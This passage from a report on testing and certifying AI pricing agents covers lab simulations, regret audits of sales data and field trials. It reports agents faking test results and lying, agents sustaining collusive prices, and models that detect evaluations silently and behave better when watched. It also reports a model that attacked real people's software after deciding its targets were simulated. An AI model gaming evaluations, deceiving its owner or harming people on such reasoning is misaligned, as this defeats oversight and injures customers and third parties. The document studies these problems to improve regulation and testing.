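Rules that bind every seller can go further, because no firm is then at a disadvantage for being the only one with a restrained agent. If both sellers in Lu and colleagues' market had to replace rational agents with moral ones, then under the profit prompt the sellers would together lose about 5 per round and customers would gain about 8. But someone would have to check which agent each firm runs, and insurers already face the risk that a firm could name one model and use another. A ban on lying is easier to enforce, since a court can read the message containing a false quote.

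Owners may also have selfish reasons to want honest agents. An agent that fakes its test results deceives its owner, and one that lies to suppliers may deceive its owner too. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces diversion. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and undo some of the effect, so extra verification does not always raise welfare. In the model with one industry, however, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare.

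This motive protects the owner better than it protects anyone else. An owner who checks for faked results has no similar reason to look for lies to outsiders that bring in money. The Vending-Bench results showed that a dishonest agent can be about as good an investment as an honest one. They do not show whether agents that deceive outsiders are also more likely to deceive their owners.

An agent with limits still goes fast if that is legal and nobody pays it to do otherwise, so payments and market rules remain necessary. Its honesty could make the payments easier to set, because the principal could ask what the detour costs instead of running the long search in Helou's method. An honest agent would answer 0.4 or decline to answer.

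## Testing how agents respond to incentives

Principals and regulators can learn more about how an agent responds to an incentive by changing the incentive in a controlled setting and recording what the agent does. Without such tests, a principal who asks an agent for its price has to trust the answer, and a regulator who writes a rule has to guess how agents will react. Ordinary benchmarks score agents under fixed incentives, so they reveal little about what an agent would do if the incentives changed.

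### Building a test

Suppose a platform wants to know whether a bonus of $10 per sale would make a pricing agent charge less. It simulates two shops that each pay $20 per unit for their goods. Customers buy only from the cheaper shop, and if its price is p dollars, they buy 100 − p units a round.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator lists everyone the price affects (the two sellers, their customers and the platform that pays the bonus) and chooses total surplus as the welfare measure. The agent then plays with and without the bonus, against a copy of itself and against a simple program that always undercuts. The results in the table are invented, and the last three columns are for round 1,000.

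| Rival | Bonus | Price, round 100 | Price, round 1,000 | Sellers' profit with bonus | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Copy | 10 | 40 | 56 | 2,024 | 968 | 2,552 |
| Undercutter | 0 | 40 | 30 | 700 | 2,450 | 3,150 |
| Undercutter | 10 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

An evaluator who stopped after 100 rounds would conclude that neither the bonus nor the rival matters. By round 1,000, the bonus has lowered the price by $4 when an agent competes against a copy of itself. Two sellers maximising their joint profit would lower it by $5, so the agents' response is 80% as strong as theory predicts.

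The bonus raises the sellers' profit by $424 a round, so it would look like a great success if judged by profit alone. But the platform pays $440 and customers gain $168, so total surplus rises by only $152. Replacing the copy with the undercutter raises total surplus by $750 without any bonus.

Experiments by Bichler and colleagues show why each part of the design matters. They paired their point-price agent with a program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The agent matched the program's price from the third round on, both kept selling, and by round 21 both had reached the price ceiling. Against an algorithm that calculated what every other price would have earned, the same agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds and then lowered it. Both prices fell to about 0.19, with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36. These were single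 runs, but a test of the second pair that ended at round 150 would have missed the fall.

How long a test needs to run depends on how fast the learners in the market adapt. In the same study, pairs of conventional learners became competitive within 10,000 rounds when both could work out what other prices would have earned, but took a median of 600,000 rounds when neither could. One check is to double the length of a test and see whether the average price changes.

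The evaluator should also describe the same payoffs in different words, because an agent may respond to the description of a payment more than to its size. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small DeepSeek model charged 1.67 on average in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the researchers rewrote the task as a maths problem with symbols in place of words like "price", the average rose to 2.83.

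Another result from the paper shows why an evaluator needs to record welfare and profit separately. When sellers were instructed to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 and each seller's average profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 a round. If every sale took place at the average price, consumer surplus would fall from about 54 to 35. An evaluator who recorded only profit could mistake this result for more competition. The rise in price is just outside the margin of error and the fall in profit is within it, so the instruction probably hurt customers and may have hurt the sellers too.

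After launch, the platform has to repeat the test, because owners change their prompts and new rivals arrive. It could offer the real bonus on some products and not on others, then compare the price difference with the $4 found in the simulation.

### Certification before deployment

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose certifying agents with games that economists use to study people. In a trust game, for example, one player gives money to another, the amount grows, and the second player decides how much to give back. An evaluator could use this game to check an agent that manages clients' money, and a repeated pricing game to check whether a seller's agent moves towards the monopoly price. The evaluator varies the payoffs and the agent's role, fits a formula to the agent's choices, and compares it with the formula that fits people's choices.

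The main example is GPT-4o, which played 50 sessions of 18 scenarios each. Its choices fit a formula that subtracts 67 cents for every dollar it is ahead of the other player, compared with 24 cents for people. The earlier finding that its choices barely respond to payoffs suggests that such an agent would be hard to steer with payments.

A good score in a cooperation game does not always predict good behaviour in a market. In the pricing simulation, GPT-4o also cooperated with its rival, which kept prices high. A fitted formula may also fail to predict prices, since the "moral" agents in the earlier training experiment charged less than their formula implied. Chen and colleagues accept that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to estimate it. A pricing agent's certificate should therefore rest mainly on pricing tests.

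Each certificate would cover a "deployment envelope" (the model version, prompt, tools, field of use and the decisions the agent may take) and would lapse if any of these changed. In the lighter version of the scheme, courts would presume a developer was not negligent if it had passed the tests and disclosed how it trained the model, though an injured party could try to prove otherwise. In the stricter version, high-impact systems would need insurance, and insurers would have reason to demand certificates.

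The lighter version creates its own moral hazard, because a certified developer bears less of the cost of any harm the tests missed and so has less reason to look for it.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further and proposes that agents be certified before they can make market decisions. Competition law tolerates high prices without an agreement partly because human sellers find it hard to sustain them without communicating. The paper argues that this justification fails if agents can sustain high prices easily, and that courts will find no evidence of intent. Lee and Park found with nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) that an agent's written reasoning is not enough to determine whether it keeps prices high. The certification paper therefore proposes presuming that reasoning agents collude and requiring firms to show through their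 agents' behaviour that they do not.

The evidence for that presumption is thin. It comes mainly from one model with 7 billion parameters, and instructions against collusion worked better on GPT-5.4. The distribution agents that Bichler and colleagues tested competed hard without such instructions. But these exceptions strengthen the case for testing, because they show that nobody can tell from a model's name whether its prices will be competitive. A developer could also meet the requirement, since adjusting the small model's internal activations lowered the average price to 1.49, close to the competitive level.

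Critics of mandatory certification could call it premature and argue that regulators should instead let firms deploy agents, then monitor the agents and punish violations. The paper answers that this works only if someone can observe a violation.

### Auditing a seller's regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) offers a way to observe a seller's response to incentives in records of real sales. It starts from the idea that a competing seller charges roughly the most profitable price, given what its rivals are doing. A seller that helps keep prices high passes up profitable price cuts, so it has high swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. Measuring external regret would not be enough, because the two shops in the earlier four-day price cycle had none.

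For each round, the seller has to log the price it charged, the number of units it sold and the probability its software gave to every possible price. The regulator also needs a range for the seller's cost, but not the software's code or any data from rivals.

The log does not show how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates this from the random variation in the seller's prices. Suppose a shop charges $2.00 with a probability of 90% and $1.80 with a probability of 10%. It sells 50 units a day at the higher price and 90 at the lower one. The audit divides each day's sales by the probability of that day's price, which gives the rare $1.80 days enough weight to represent the days when the shop charged $2.00. If each unit costs $1, the shop earns $50 a day at $2.00 and $72 at $1.80. Always charging $1.80 would have earned it $22 more on nine days out of ten, so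 its regret averages $19.80 a day.

Because the regulator does not know the true cost, the audit uses the plausible cost that makes the seller look best. The seller passes if

lowest estimated regret over all plausible costs + margin of error ≤ limit

This concession is the audit's main weakness. If its units cost $1.55, the shop would earn $22.50 at either price and have no regret, so a regulator who considers that cost plausible has to pass the shop.

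Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem with ordinary learning software. Two Q-learning sellers usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was only 0.003, so under a regret limit of 0.006 the seller would pass the test if the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was possible. The software had the correct cost, so nobody had lied about it. A regulator could narrow the range of possible costs by investigating the seller's costs or by requiring pricing software to log the cost its user enters.

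If every seller in a market has almost no calibrated regret at its true cost, prices cannot stay above the equilibrium range of the one-round game. One seller passing a regret audit guarantees less, because a rival can lead a low-regret seller into charging high prices, although the rival would then fail its own audit.

An agent can pass the test even when its prices reduce welfare. In the earlier example of one seller with a cost of 20, the monopoly price of 60 destroys a quarter of the surplus, yet the seller has no regret because no other price earns more. Failing the test also doesn't prove harm, since Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents could fail it by charging less than the most profitable price.

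The audit also needs a lot of data. With k possible prices, each charged with a probability of at least π, the number of rounds that guarantees a given margin of error with confidence 1 − α is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / margin)² × (1/π + 1)²

The formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds for ten prices, a minimum probability of 1%, 95% confidence and a margin of 5% of the highest price. At one round a second, that would take more than 200 years. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, however, and the simulation with Q-learning sellers produced its estimates from a million rounds. Even so, the method suits fast online markets much better than shops that change their prices weekly.

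The 2024 version also requires the seller to try every price now and then, which costs money. The 2025 version drops this requirement and fills in untried prices with the sales figures least favorable to the seller. If the shop in the example never charged $1.90, the audit would use 90 units for that price, as many as at $1.80. This allows a larger number of competitive sellers to pass, and missing data never helps a seller that is not competing.

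Both versions of the audit assess what happened, not the software that caused it. A seller that tossed a coin to choose between a competitive program and a collusive one would pass if the competitive one came up. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of the sales data alone can avoid this limitation, so the regulator has to keep repeating the audit.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators cannot rely on a model to say that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in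 only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but published little about how those choices changed. An evaluator can estimate the effect by running the same test with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. When peralice did this, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less with the sentence, while the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Test results for two versions of the same model can therefore need very different corrections.

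This comparison may still understate the problem. If the agent suspects a test even without the sentence, the evaluator never sees how it behaves when it is sure the customers are real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. They studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the agent suspects it is being tested, and evaluators should check it against records of real transactions.

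### Too many settings, artificial customers

Configuration has a large effect on prices, but Bichler and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every combination of settings. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 configurations. Testing each against five rivals, with 20 runs per pairing, would take 102,400 runs.

The deployment envelope makes the task manageable because the evaluator tests only the configuration that the owner will use, but it also requires frequent retesting. An owner who edits the prompt every week would need either a new certificate each time or a rule about which edits are too small to matter. Such a rule is hard to write because seemingly harmless wording can change prices.

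Another doubt is that simulated customers follow a fixed demand formula, whereas real ones compare shops, remember bad service and change their habits. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that this objection would rule out all simulations, and that nobody can measure excess profits in real markets, where demand is unknown. It adds that simple simulations probably understate collusion, because real markets have stable sets of rivals and predictable demand.

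This reply is only partly convincing. Regret audits can measure live markets by estimating demand from real sales. Real markets also contain things that lowered prices in experiments, such as extra sellers and rivals that are less patient or less well informed, so the bias could go either way. Simulations are more reliable for comparing two incentives under the same conditions than for predicting the price real customers will pay. An evaluator can bring a simulation closer to the real market by fitting the demand formula to the owner's past sales, and can then check whether the result changes under other plausible formulas.

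### Scores that become targets

A published score gives developers a reason to train for the test. Chen and colleagues consider a firm that adds software to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. They propose drawing each test's payoffs, wording and setting from a very large set of variants and keeping the exact choice secret. Testers would also notice an agent that plays fair whatever the payoffs, because its choices would not change with them. They would also ban software that detects tests, as emissions law bans "defeat devices" in cars, so that using it would itself be a violation.

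A firm that fails a secret test cannot easily check whether the test was fair. A certifier could publish the types of game and the pass mark in advance, but release the variants it uses only after replacing them.

Fresh variants don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. If certificates depended only on sellers' profit, with lower profit scoring better, the instruction that lowered profit and raised prices would improve an agent's score. A certifier that also measured consumer surplus would detect the harm to buyers.

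### One agent and a whole market

Certifying one agent cannot guarantee the price in a market with several agents. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, replacing one of two patient agents with an impatient one cut the gap between the market price and the competitive price by more than half. The remaining patient agent was the same in both markets, so no single score for that agent could predict the price in both.

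Agents can be tested in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten certified agents can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four, if a group can include copies of the same agent. A certifier could instead test each agent against a small panel that includes a copy of that agent, a fast learner, a slow learner and the most common agents in its market. Reporting the worst result as well as the average would show whether some rivals lead to high prices.

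Regret audits avoid the need to test every combination of agents because they examine the market that actually formed. But they detect problems only after customers have paid, so they cannot replace testing before launch.

### Laboratory tests, live audits and field trials

Each method answers a different question about the same agent.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
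|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Whether a change in payment, rule or rival causes a change in price, and who gains in the simulation | Whether real customers, and an agent that believes they are real, would behave the same way |
| Regret audit of live data | Whether a seller's actual prices were close to the most profitable ones for some plausible cost | Why the prices were what they were, and whether customers were better or worse off |
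| Field trial | What a change did to real prices and sales in the places that took part | Rare harms, later effects, and markets with other rivals |

In a field trial, a platform would offer its bonus to randomly chosen sellers and compare their prices with those of the rest. Random choice matters because sellers who volunteer may differ from those who do not. Competition can still distort the comparison. If a seller with the bonus cuts its price and a rival without the bonus cuts its own in response, the two prices will look alike and the bonus will seem to have had no effect.

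A trial can also miss an effect if it gives the software to only one of two competitors. At the German petrol stations, margins rose significantly only where both neighbouring competitors had adopted pricing software, so a trial that gave it to one station in each neighbourhood would probably have found no harm. Researchers would need to assign the software to whole neighbourhoods, which means that 200 stations in 100 pairs would give them only 100 independent observations.

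Field trials also expose real people to whatever goes wrong. A platform could limit this exposure by using simulations to discard the worst bonuses, trying the best remaining one in a few towns, and agreeing beforehand on a price at which it would end the trial.
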